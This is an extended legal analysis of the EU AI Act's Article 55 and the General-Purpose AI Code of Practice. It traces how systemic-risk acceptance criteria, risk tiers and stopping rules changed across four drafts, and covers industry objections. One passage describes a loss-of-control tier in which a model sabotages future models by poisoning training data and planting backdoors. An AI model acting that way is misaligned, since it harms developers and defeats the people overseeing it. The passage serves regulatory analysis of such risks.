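Critics can fairly object that the middle column has so little in it for a reason. Article 9's wording on acceptable risk goes back to the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the Act's negotiators could have copied it into Article 55, but they did not. Lawyers regularly infer from such a difference that the omission was deliberate.

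The timing weakens that inference a little. The negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models late and under pressure, so they may not have compared the two articles. It is equally possible that someone proposed the sentence and it was rejected. Outsiders cannot check because the trilogue was closed.

A better reply is that lawmakers who wanted the risks from general-purpose models to be acceptable would still have had good reason not to copy Article 9. Under Article 9, providers must judge a system mostly against its "intended purpose". The thresholds in paragraph 8 must be appropriate to that purpose, and paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and some of its systemic risks depend on what thousands of other companies build with it.

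It would also be odd if the Act required the residual risk of recruitment software to be acceptable but had no such requirement for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic. This argument isn't conclusive, though, because France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter rules for these models.

The most persuasive reply is that lawmakers left the question to codes. The Act sets detailed requirements for providers of high-risk systems, but gives providers of general-purpose models short, general duties and a process for working out the details. On this view, lawmakers deliberately left acceptance criteria out of Article 55 so that codes could settle them later. Article 56(2)(d), which lists the management of systemic risks among the subjects codes should cover, fits this reading better than the view that the Act rules out acceptance criteria. The comparison with Article 9 therefore shows that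 Article 55 contains no express duty to set criteria, but it is weak evidence against an implied one.

Copying the sentence would not have set a level of risk anyway. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the requirements for high-risk systems aim to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the Act's criteria are often abstract, so it partly leaves providers and deployers to assess the concrete risk.

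### How close the Code's wording is to Article 9

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to determine whether "each identified" systemic risk and the "overall" systemic risk are acceptable. Article 9(5) similarly refers to "each hazard" and the "overall" residual risk. Under both texts, a product can pass on every individual risk and still fail on the total.

There is no public evidence that the chairs took this structure from Article 9. Both texts could reflect ordinary safety engineering, since manufacturers also consider individual and overall residual risk under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. AI companies' existing safety frameworks are a less likely source because, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they tend to focus on individual risks, and their criteria for accepting the combined risk are often absent or implicit.

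The differences in wording also affect how finely a provider must divide its assessment. A hazard is a source of harm, such as a faulty sensor, and one hazard can give rise to several risks. The Code applies its criteria to a systemic risk, such as cyber offence, which is much broader and can have many sources. A signatory could therefore make a single judgement about cyber offence that covers phishing, attacks on power grids and the discovery of new software flaws, whereas a provider assessing each hazard would have to break the problem down further.

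Article 9(5) also requires the provider's measures to achieve a particular result. Measure 4.1 mostly requires a procedure, although the word "ensures" brings it closer to Article 9(5). Even so, an official checking a high-risk system can ask directly whether its residual risk is acceptable, while an official checking a signatory will usually start with whether the company followed and justified its own method.

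### Whether a code can go further than the Act

If Article 55 does not require acceptance criteria, critics can argue that the Code may not require them either, because a code may specify existing duties but not create new ones. The Act supports this general principle. Codes exist to "contribute to the proper application" of the Act, and even the binding rules that the Commission could have adopted in place of a failed code were limited to implementing Articles 53 and 55. If the Commission could not have added a duty through binding rules, the experts who drafted the Code could hardly have added one through a voluntary code.

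The Code creates no duty for providers that have not accepted it, since Article 55(2) lets them show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Code as binding only its signatories and unable to discharge a duty, and notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describe it as a "guiding document" and state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

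*Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, mistakenly states that compliance with the Code brings a presumption of conformity. The mistake matters here because a presumption would make the Code look much more like legislation. The paper correctly states that the Code leaves other ways of complying open, citing the chapter on Article 56 by Zlatko Grigorov and Ludivine Stewart in the Cambridge Commentary.

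A guide to compliance can include more than the legal minimum. If a law required "adequate" fire precautions, an official guide could recommend sprinklers in every room even if a court would accept fewer. Builders who followed the guide could be confident that they had complied, but others could still argue that their precautions were adequate. Article 56 seems to allow for this, because it requires codes to cover "at least" the obligations in the Act. The Commission assesses whether a code covers those obligations, not whether it goes beyond them. Its positive assessment of the Code therefore does not mean that Article 55 requires every measure in it.

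This reply is a good defence of the Code, but it treats acceptance criteria as one sufficient way to comply, so it cannot be combined with a claim that the Code proves them necessary. Anyone who thinks that non-signatories need criteria has to argue from Article 55 itself.

A company that has not signed the Code might tell the AI Office that it reduces every systemic risk as far as is reasonably practicable and has no threshold for acceptable risk. The Office could not reject this approach just because Measure 4.1 requires criteria, since the company never agreed to Measure 4.1. It would have to show that the approach fails to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks adequately. That would be difficult if the model had weak capabilities in the dangerous areas, but if the model could give serious help to a bioweapons programme, the Office would have a strong case that no approach is adequate without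 a point at which the company would stop.

A company could also reject the Code's tiers but set acceptance criteria of a different type, such as a maximum estimated probability of mass casualties. The reasons for reading a stopping point into Article 55 would then support the company's position, because nothing in the article requires capability tiers rather than estimates of risk. If anything, estimates fit the Act's definition of risk better.

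### Whether mitigating can mean stopping

The Code's commitment not to proceed is more intrusive than a duty to set acceptance criteria. Mitigating a risk usually means making it less severe while continuing the activity, whereas a company that shelves a model has abandoned the activity. The Act seems to distinguish the two, since Article 93 lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model as steps the Commission can request in addition to mitigation measures.

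This objection is not very strong when applied to the release of a model. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that stem from "the placing on the market", and if no safeguard brings such a risk down to an acceptable level, delaying the release is the only mitigation left. The Code also allows milder steps than a complete halt, which fits the requirement in Article 56(2)(d) that measures be proportionate. A provider that knew its model posed an unacceptable risk, could not reduce it and released the model anyway would breach Article 55 on almost any reading.

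Development is a much harder case, although *Article 55* on its face supports the Code's decision to cover it. The article lists development before "the placing on the market, or the use" of models. A model can also cause harm before release, for instance if someone steals it during training or if the company gives it broad access to internal computer systems.

But the Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market, and leaves out pre-release research models and prototypes, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* similarly concludes that a model used only in-house stays outside the Act until its public release, unless the company builds it into an internal AI system and puts that system into service.

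The two provisions are difficult to fit together. If a model is not yet a regulated model while a company is developing it, it is unclear what Article 55 means by the risks of developing it. There are a few ways to make sense of the text:

- **Continued development.** Companies go on training and modifying models that are already on the market. The Act clearly applies to these models, so the word "development" has a meaning even on the narrowest reading.
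- **Responsibility on release.** Once a company places a model on the market, it becomes answerable for how it handled the earlier risks. A company that intends to release a model would therefore be wise to manage those risks from the start.
- **The whole lifecycle.** Duties apply from the large pre-training run onwards, as in the Commission guidelines that METR quotes. Recital 114 points in this direction, since it calls for appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle" and for evaluations before a model is first placed on the market.

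The lifecycle reading gives the most support to the Code, but it has a practical problem. If a company finds halfway through training that its model is dangerous and abandons the project, it never places the model on the market and so never becomes subject to Article 55 for that model. If it instead finishes training and uses the model only for its own research, it may also stay outside the Act. A legal duty to pause would then apply only to companies that later release the model, which is a strange way to regulate a risk that exists during training.

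A signatory has made a broader promise, because its commitment not to proceed with development applies whether or not it later decides to sell. This part of the stopping rule has the weakest basis in the Act and gives critics their best case that the Code adds something new. It may also have the most practical value, because a company could do a lot with a powerful model before releasing it.

### Who may set the level

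Even if Article 55 requires companies to keep systemic risk at an acceptable level, who may set that level is a separate question. The Code leaves that choice to each signatory.

Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, objects to this kind of arrangement in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025). He argues that lawmakers did not know what harms advanced models would cause and used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their uncertainty. The Act's tests, such as computing power and number of users, identify which models to regulate, but not the specific risks a model poses or how to mitigate them. That work passes to the Code and technical standards, which companies help to shape, and then to the companies' own evaluations, so the businesses that create the risk help to define their own obligations.

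Carey expects companies to focus on risks that they can measure as a result. As evidence, he cites the third draft of the Code, which moved risks to fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration". He also expects that codes can become a way for an industry to develop its own morality, as one study found in online gambling.

Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy* presents a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis on a related problem. It examines vague and overlapping terms in the legal definition, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", and considers whether providers will exploit the ambiguity.

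Carey wrote before the Code was final, and the final text addresses part of his complaint. Companies cannot use their own definitions to exclude the four specified risks. Two of these, loss of control and harmful manipulation, are very hard to measure, which suggests that companies did not manage to confine the list to risks they could quantify. But he was right about fundamental rights, which remain largely outside the list.

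His argument applies more strongly to acceptance criteria than to the choice of risks, because the Code now largely settles which risks count but leaves almost entirely open how much risk is acceptable.

The usual defence of letting providers set their own acceptance criteria is that they know their models best. Carey accepts that this looks reasonable and that delegating such decisions is not unusual in risk regulation, although he finds it somewhat unusual for risks this severe. One of his examples supports delegation. EU rules on fishing nets once set mesh sizes that let small fish escape, with the aim of protecting stocks. Scientists later questioned the policy because removing the large fish had weakened the gene pool. If lawmakers had written a level of acceptable AI risk into the Act in 2024, it could have gone out of date in the same way, and much faster.

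A developer is well placed to estimate how likely its model is to help an attacker, and perhaps how much damage the attack would do. But knowing how the model works gives the developer no special authority to decide whether a 1% chance of that damage is acceptable, because that is a judgement about other people's safety. Developers also have a financial interest in the decision.

Companies could make up for this by consulting outsiders, but there is little sign that they do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no provider that documented a process for setting its risk tolerances, and gave almost every provider 0% for seeking external guidance on them. That evidence dates from 2025, when the Code was new, but it suggests that companies had been using their discretion without explaining how.

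Another defence is that the Commission has the final say, since it can have a model restricted or withdrawn. This power limits companies' discretion, but usually only after release, and only if officials disagree strongly enough to act.

How much the Commission can do with that power depends partly on whether Article 55 implies a standard of acceptable risk. If it does, "acceptable" is a term of EU law, and a company's criteria are its proposal for what that term requires. The Commission, and ultimately the Court of Justice, can then reject the criteria as too lax even if the company applied them faithfully. If Article 55 implies no such standard, the Commission can still ask whether a signatory has justified its criteria and kept to them, but it has less ground for insisting on stricter criteria.

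So the reading that imposes more on companies also leaves them less freedom to choose their own limits, and it is the best answer to Carey. That reading would require the Commission to form its own view of how much systemic risk is acceptable, with no figure in the Act to start from.

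## How the requirement changed from the first draft to the final text

The Act does not say how much systemic risk is acceptable, so the chairs, who began drafting in October 2024, had to decide how the Code would handle that question. They could draw on existing commitments, because most of the companies likely to sign had already promised governments that they would set limits on risk. Article 56(1) also requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it facilitates a code.

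### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

Sixteen companies made that promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included the best-known companies that later signed the Code, and Meta, which did not sign it.

Under the commitments, each company sets its own thresholds at which it would regard a severe risk as "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explains how it chose them. It monitors how close its models are to the thresholds, describes the safeguards that will keep risks below them, and sets out what it will do if a model crosses one. The company promises not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments are voluntary, and no public body enforces them.

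Some companies had written stopping rules tied to their own risk levels before Seoul, so the idea did not originate with the chairs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels with stricter safeguards at each, and committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated models low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. It barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place, and from continuing to develop one that still scored critical.

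### The first draft, 14 November 2024

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the Seoul commitments among its sources, along with the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks that governments signed in 2023.

The wording confirms that the draft drew on the Seoul commitments. Under Sub-Measure 9.3, signatories had to sort a model's dangerous capabilities, dangerous propensities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark the point at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which is close to the wording of the Seoul commitments. Measure 12 required signatories to match each tier, or each of their chosen risk indicators, with safeguards that would at least keep systemic risk below the intolerable level. These included protection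 for unreleased model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), which the Seoul commitments also mention.

The first draft resembled the Seoul commitments less closely on the decision to proceed. Sub-Measure 14.1 required a signatory to write down the conditions under which it would stop developing a model, remove it from deployment or delete it. Sub-Measure 14.2 also required it to describe when it could continue, for example after improving its mitigations or "through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". On its face, this allowed a company to reach its own intolerable tier and go ahead because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Measure 12 suggests otherwise, since its safeguards were supposed to keep risk below that tier in any case. Still, the Seoul commitments contain no exception for benefits, so the first draft was arguably weaker here than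 a promise that many of the same companies had already made.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, it also did not require signatories to justify where they set their tiers. It was stricter than the commitments about disclosure to regulators, since signatories had to send the AI Office a safety report on each model before the decision it concerned. This had to be the same report the company used internally.

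Measure 12 required signatories to keep risk below the intolerable level and to describe how they would minimise it "beyond that". This two-part requirement, which later became less prominent, resembles ALARP as British regulators apply it, with an upper limit and a duty to keep reducing risk even when it is below that limit.

The chairs presented all of this as provisional. They used boxes of open questions to ask whether a standard or consensus on tiers was forming, and whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

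### The second draft, 19 December 2024

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) renamed the levels "risk tiers" and replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable". The renaming answered the chairs' question about severity. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory could define its tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, the expected scale and type of use, or a combination of these.

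Signatories now had to describe and justify their tiers for every systemic risk they identified. For each risk, one tier had to mark an unacceptable level, "potentially in the absence of" suitable mitigations. If a model reached an unacceptable tier, the signatory needed safeguards that it could show would return the risk to an acceptable level. If no such safeguards existed yet, the signatory had to say so in its Framework.

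Measure 4.2 also came closer than anything in the other three versions to taking the choice of risk limit away from the companies. Where possible, signatories were to define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". To do so, they had to align their choices with best practice and international approaches and follow any AI Office guidance, including guidance on the unacceptable level. With such guidance, a public authority would in effect have set the risk limit for every signatory. But the guidance did not exist and the requirement applied only where possible, so the practical effect might have been small.

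The rules on whether to proceed also became firmer. Commitment 9 required signatories to compare the results of their analysis with their risk tiers and, at a minimum, to assess whether the risk was acceptable. Commitment 13 required them to state in their Frameworks when they would stop because their mitigations could not keep risk below the unacceptable level. To resume, they needed better mitigations and a new assessment demonstrating that these worked. Signatories could no longer resume on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis, although Measure 5.3 still encouraged them to consider a model's benefits when justifying its release.

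The chairs added a box after most commitments to explain what they had changed. For the commitments on identifying, analysing and evaluating risk, they wrote that they mainly aimed to follow existing risk-management standards closely. The second draft accordingly defines risk assessment as a process that includes "risk evaluation", as ISO's vocabulary does. This is good evidence of how the chairs understood "assess" in Article 55, but it can't show what the lawmakers meant by it a year earlier.

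The first draft required signatories to state when their decisions would have input or "require authorisation" from outsiders, including the AI Office. Some readers could have taken this as a step towards licensing. Measure 13.4 of the second draft clarified that signatories only had to disclose whether outsiders were involved, and cited the corresponding Seoul commitment as its model.

### The third draft, 11 March 2025

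The term "systemic risk acceptance criteria" first appears as a heading in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Measure II.1.2 required signatories to define criteria for each systemic risk they identified. For each risk on the Code's own list, the criteria had to include tiers that were, for the first time, measurable, and at least one tier still had to mark an unacceptable level. Signatories also had to describe how they would judge whether a model's risk was unacceptable "independently of" those tiers, presumably so that a model with modest test scores could still be judged unacceptable.

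The chairs made tiers optional for all other risks because stakeholders had told them that tiers did not always suit those risks. They deleted the fixed and comparable scale because, they explained, it contradicted signatories' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The contradiction was real, since no common scale fits both a company that defines its tiers by expected deaths and one that defines them by test scores. But the chairs could also have resolved it by reducing that freedom, which would have made companies easier to compare. Signatories still had to align their criteria with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, or with AI Office guidance where available.

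The third draft is also the only version to illustrate what an unacceptable tier might look like. The chairs offered two partial examples and stressed that they endorsed the structure, not the content:

- **Cyber offence.** The model can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. Before a model reaches this tier, the company needs security at level 4 on a five-level scale by RAND, an American research institute. The example notes that such security does not exist yet.
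- **Loss of control.** The model sabotages the development and use of future models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors. The company should use monitoring, fine-tuning and other controls to keep a model from ever reaching this tier.

The cyber tier describes a capability that is dangerous without the right protection, while the loss-of-control tier describes something a model has already done. A company whose model reaches the loss-of-control tier has therefore already suffered the harm it wanted to prevent. That tier would be of little use for deciding whether to release a model, because an evaluator needs to detect the danger before the sabotage happens.

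Commitment II.5 and Measure II.5.2 differed on how strictly the criteria bound a company's decision to proceed. Under the commitment, signatories would use the comparison with their criteria "to inform the decision", which suggests that a company could also weigh other factors. The measure was much firmer. It required a company that deemed a risk unacceptable to take appropriate steps to make it acceptable, such as adding mitigations or holding the model back, and then repeat the analysis before proceeding. A company following it would have had little room to treat the result as one factor among several. However, commitments rank above measures in the Code, so a lawyer could have argued that the commitment's softer wording prevailed.

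### The final text, 10 July 2025

The final version settled that conflict. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This goes slightly further than Measure II.5.2 of the third draft, which required action when a signatory found that a risk was unacceptable. Under the final text, a signatory that has reached no conclusion may not proceed either.

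Three other changes affected the criteria themselves. One is that companies must now base their tiers on capabilities, whereas all three drafts had also allowed tiers based on other things. A company can no longer define a tier purely by expected deaths or euros of damage, even though such tiers would fit the Act's definition of risk better. The chairs' earlier comments suggest why. In the third draft, they limited the duty to forecast future tiers to those that depend on capabilities, because stakeholders had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. It is also harder to measure whether a model has reached a tier defined by such outcomes.

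The final text is also the first to refer expressly to the "overall" systemic risk as well as each individual risk. It no longer requires any tier to mark an unacceptable risk. The nearest equivalent is a requirement for at least one tier that the model has not reached.

That last change is smaller than it looks, because in all three drafts the unacceptable tier could mean unacceptable without safeguards, so reaching it mostly meant that the company needed strong protection. Under the final text, companies must still describe the safeguards for every tier in their Frameworks, but they no longer have to name a level of capability or harm that they regard as too much. Such a statement would have shown outsiders directly how cautious a company was.

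The reasons for these last changes are harder to trace because the final chapter lacks the boxes in which the chairs explained their edits to the second and third drafts. Members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted them on significant late changes, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, while most providers had reportedly seen the full text.

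### The four versions compared

"Not settled" in the table means the wording supports more than one answer. The numbers refer to measures, sub-measures or commitments in the relevant version.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the levels | Tiers of severity (9.3) | Risk tiers (4.2) | Systemic risk tiers, as part of acceptance criteria (II.1.2) | Systemic risk tiers, as one kind of acceptance criterion (4.1) |
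| Basis of the levels | Capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk | Capabilities, scenarios, expected harm, or scale and type of use | Capabilities, propensities, outcomes, scenarios, expected harm or risk estimates | Capabilities, with other measures optional |
| Must one level mark unacceptable risk? | Yes, "intolerable" | Yes, for every identified risk | Yes, for every listed risk | No, but one tier must lie beyond the model |
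| Must the levels be measurable? | Not settled | Not settled | Yes | Yes |
| What must the company do when a model reaches a level? | Apply the safeguards it has matched to that level (12) | Apply the safeguards it has matched to that level, or have stated that none exist (4.3) | Apply its safeguards; if the risk is unacceptable, take steps to make it acceptable (II.5.2) | Apply the safeguards for the tier (1.1); if the risk is unacceptable, put that right and reassess (4.2) |
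| Does the comparison control the decision to proceed? | Not settled (12, 14.1, 14.2) | Yes, through conditions the company writes (13.1, 13.2) | Not settled (II.5, II.5.2) | Yes (4.2) |
| Safety margin | None | "Considerable" (10.10) | "Sufficiently wide" (II.4.12) | "Appropriate" (4.1) |
| Numerical targets for the criteria | None | Yes | None | None |

The first draft left unclear whether the tiers had to be measurable, because Sub-Measure 9.2 required "systemic risk indicators" without stating that the tiers had to be based on them. The second draft required companies to use a fixed and comparable scale, which would normally imply measurement, but only where possible.

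As an example of the row on the decision to proceed, suppose a company's model gives real help to people planning biological attacks. The company has a filter that it cannot make reliable, and it believes that the model's value for medical research outweighs the danger. Under the first draft, it could have argued for release with a cost-benefit analysis. Under the second, it would have had to show that the risk was below the level it had itself defined as unacceptable, which it could not do with an unreliable filter. Under the third, it would have had to take steps under Measure II.5.2, but could have cited the word "inform" to defend a release. The stopping rule in the final text has no exception for benefits, so the company would have to hold the model back or restrict it until it could find the risk acceptable.

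The company could also loosen its criteria under any of the four versions, although from the second draft onwards it would have had to justify the new ones.

### Key performance indicators

The Act itself mentions key performance indicators, since Article 56(4) envisages that codes will include them "as appropriate". The chairs planned for them in the first draft but wrote none for the criteria. In the second draft they added dozens, most of them percentages with a target. The ones that concerned acceptance criteria were:

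- the share of identified risks with an unacceptable tier and an explanation of how the company chose it (target: 100%);
- the share of risk tiers with a description of mitigations, or a statement that none exist yet (target: 100%);
- the share of tiers not yet reached for which the company had estimated a timeline (target: 100%).

These indicators would have been easy to check, but they only measured whether a company had filled in its Framework. A company could have given every risk it identified an unacceptable tier so extreme that no model would reach it for a decade. If it attached an explanation to each tier, it would have scored 100% on the first indicator, the same as a company that chose its tiers carefully. The draft also had no indicator for whether a company had stopped when its own conditions required it.

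In the third draft's drafting plan, the chairs wrote that they had removed the indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told stakeholders not to expect any indicators in the final Code. techUK (2025), a British trade association, described the removal as one of the major changes from the second draft. The chairs' main stated reason was that many indicators were vulnerable to specification gaming, in which a provider meets the letter of a target but defeats its purpose. One example was a target for engineering hours spent drawing out a model's capabilities, set at 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest internal project unrelated to safety. The chairs decided that this target did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would have been insufficient anyway.

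They gave these reasons for removing the indicators on model evaluations and monitoring, and did not comment separately on the tier indicators. But the same reasoning applies to the tier indicators, as the company with five extreme tiers shows. Removing them also changed little, because the most important one only measured compliance with a requirement in Measure 4.2 that each identified risk have an unacceptable tier. The second draft had set a 100% target for that indicator. The third draft kept the requirement for the listed risks, but the final text dropped it, within seven months of the second draft.

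### From sixteen commitments to ten

The third draft had sixteen safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the final chapter has ten. Most of the reduction came from merging commitments. For example, the separate commitments on documentation and public transparency became parts of Commitment 10, and the commitment to assess the Framework's adequacy moved into the measure on updating it.

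The merging mattered most for acceptance criteria. The second draft had spread the relevant rules across Commitment 4 (the tiers), Commitment 9 (the comparison), Measure 10.10 (the safety margin) and Commitment 13 (the decision). The third draft combined the comparison and the decision in Commitment II.5, but left the criteria in the commitment on the Framework and the margin among the rules on testing. The chairs explained that they wanted to streamline the process, and that they had renamed "risk evaluation" as "acceptance determination" because readers might confuse the old term with model evaluations.

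The final Commitment 4 contains all of these steps, which is tidier and also closes gaps. Under the second draft, a company could have properly carried out the comparison in Commitment 9 and still disputed whether the result triggered anything in Commitment 13, because the company wrote the conditions for stopping. In the final text, Measure 4.1 requires the company to determine whether the systemic risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2, not the company, sets the consequence.

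### The safety margin

The first draft required companies to test thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating what a model can do, but it had no safety margin. The second draft added one in two places. The phrase "margin of safety" appeared in Measure 4.3, on how companies justify their mitigations. Measure 10.10 required a "considerable" margin when companies used test results to decide which mitigations a tier needed. That margin had to reflect possible under-elicitation, improvements after release and general uncertainty.

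The third draft required the safety margin to be "sufficiently wide" and, where possible, expressed as a number. Companies also had to consider how accurate similar assessments had been and whether their mitigations would keep working. The chairs explained that margins were crucial but still "a developing practice", so where numbers were not possible, companies could use qualitative margins or other approaches, such as setting milestones conservatively.

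The final text requires only that the safety margin be "appropriate" and drops the preference for a numerical one. But Measure 4.1 now makes the margin part of deciding whether the risk is acceptable, so a company must apply one whatever evidence it relies on. Under the second draft, a company that relied more on expert judgement than on test results could have claimed that Measure 10.10 did not apply to it.

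So the final text requires a narrower margin on paper, but the requirement is harder to avoid. I expect the second change to matter more, because nobody had defined "considerable" or "sufficiently wide" either, so a company could have called almost any margin considerable.

### Whether the requirement became stricter

The rules became stricter about what a company must do with its criteria, but looser about what the criteria must contain. The strongest evidence of the stricter rules is the stopping rule. In November 2024, each company would have written its own stopping conditions, possibly with an exception for benefits. By July 2025, the Code itself set a condition that applies to every signatory. Duties to use measurable tiers, consider the overall risk and justify how the criteria ensure an acceptable result were also added between the two versions.

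By the final text, the drafters had removed the provisions that would have tied a company's limit to a standard outside the company. They dropped the comparable scale in March 2025. The third draft still required signatories to align their criteria with recognised international best practice or AI Office guidance, but Measure 4.1 does not. Signatories must still have a state-of-the-art Framework, but that standard mostly concerns methods.

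The duty to keep reducing risk below the limit has also weakened. Measure II.5.1 of the third draft required a company to consider reducing a risk further even after finding it acceptable. The final commitments on mitigation aim only at acceptable risk. In a recital in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with something less advanced. This makes up for some of the change, but a recital guides interpretation and does not replace a specific duty.

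The disclosure requirements also became looser. The first draft required a safety report before each decision, but under the final text a signatory can deliver its Model Report on the day of release, and in some cases later. The Framework now needs only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier, whereas the third draft required as much detail as the science allowed, along with the safeguards' foreseeable limits.

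The chairs referred to "challenging legal constraints" in their statement on the final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. The main constraint is that a code may spell out the duties in the Act but not add to them, and the drafts show its influence. In the first draft, signatories would publish their safety documents to help the wider ecosystem understand systemic risks. By the third, they had to publish information only where necessary to assess or mitigate those risks, which is much closer to the wording of Article 55.

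But this constraint does not explain well what happened to the acceptance criteria. If the chairs had removed whatever had the weakest basis in the Act, they should have started with the promise not to proceed with development, yet that promise became firmer. A requirement to mark one tier as unacceptable would have been easier to defend, because a company would only have to state its own limit.

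Legal caution may better explain why the chairs deleted the comparable scale. Letting the AI Office determine the unacceptable level through guidance would have given it a power to set limits that the Act does not clearly grant. But the chairs said they deleted the scale because it conflicted with companies' flexibility, and there is no public evidence that legal advice played a part.

A simpler explanation is that the chairs could agree on a procedure much more easily than on a limit. Company frameworks already had levels, safeguards and conditions for stopping, so a stricter version would hold companies to promises that many had made in Seoul. A common limit would have required someone to decide how much risk of a pandemic or a major cyberattack Europeans should accept, and no government had done so. The chairs had nine months and no agreed method for measuring most of the risks, and the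 text would work only if companies signed it.

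## What industry and civil society objected to

The Code needed signatures, so a company that disliked a draft could threaten not to sign, while other participants had no comparable leverage. Companies and trade associations mostly complained that the Code went further than the Act. Civil society groups, and several politicians who had negotiated the Act, mostly complained that the Code left risks to fundamental rights to the companies' discretion. The published objections rarely concern the acceptance criteria, and two critics of the third draft praised the criteria.

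### Objections that the Code goes beyond the Act

Meta made the most prominent objection. On 18 July 2025, eight days after the final Code came out, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kaplan did not identify the measures, so his statement does not show whether Meta objected to the acceptance criteria.

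The final wording probably mattered little to Meta's decision not to sign. Euronews (2025) reported that Kaplan had already ruled out signing in February, when the second draft was the latest version. Meta had also promised at Seoul to set risk thresholds and hold back models that crossed them, so it is unlikely to have objected to thresholds in principle. It may have objected to making the same promise to a regulator that could check whether Meta kept it.

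More detailed objections are public because of German lobbying law. An entry in Germany's lobbying register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), lists papers on the Code that Google Germany sent to ministries and members of parliament in Berlin. One is a joint paper by several providers, marked "confidential", the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google Germany sent to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025. The providers argued that the second draft exceeded the Act on copyright, transparency, audits and the compulsory use of outside assessors. Four of their demands concerned how companies assess systemic risk, and they had mixed success:

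- **Outside assessment.** The providers wanted this to be optional. They called it "a red line" to give outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings. The final Code still normally requires independent external evaluators.
- **Checks on the Framework.** The second draft had companies assess every six months whether they were following their Frameworks. The providers wanted to delete this commitment, or at least make the assessment annual. The final Code requires it once a year.
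- **Repeated evaluations.** The providers wanted to replace six-monthly evaluations with new ones after material changes. The final Code requires both, though the six-monthly reports apply only to the most capable models.
- **Assessment before release.** The providers saw no need for a separate assessment at this stage if a company had dealt with the risks during training. The final Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

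These demands affect the evidence to which a company applies its acceptance criteria. For example, a company that skipped the assessment before release would be judging a finished model from tests of an unfinished one. But the providers did not ask the chairs to delete the risk tiers, the unacceptable level or the conditions for stopping. They even relied on the Framework, which contains the tiers, to argue against the extra assessments, saying that it and each model's safety report gave the AI Office enough to judge compliance.

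The providers also made a general complaint that could still have affected the criteria. They did not want to promise to follow AI Office guidance that did not yet exist. Measure 4.2 of the second draft included such a promise for guidance on where the unacceptable level of risk lies. The providers did not mention that measure, but the final text no longer ties acceptance criteria to the Office's guidance.

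Trade associations raised similar points. In *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), eco, a German association of about 1,000 internet companies, objected to compulsory outside assessment. It noted that Recital 114 of the Act mentions testing by external experts only as an option. It also argued that the Act was a democratically agreed balance of interests, so any additions should go through the legislature. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve digital associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, mainly because of its reporting duties.

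The US government opposed the Code as a whole. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent a letter, which is not public, to the Commission and several European governments. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) reported that, according to a person familiar with the letter who spoke to Bloomberg, the US called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause implementation of the entire Act until it had addressed American concerns. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter but did not grant the request, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect that August.

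Others have complained that the Code requires too little. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* describes an inquiry that began in February 2026, after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempts companies from some of the energy reporting that the Act requires. Energy reporting has no bearing on acceptance criteria, but the inquiry shows that the Code can require less than the Act as well as more.

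### Why other companies signed

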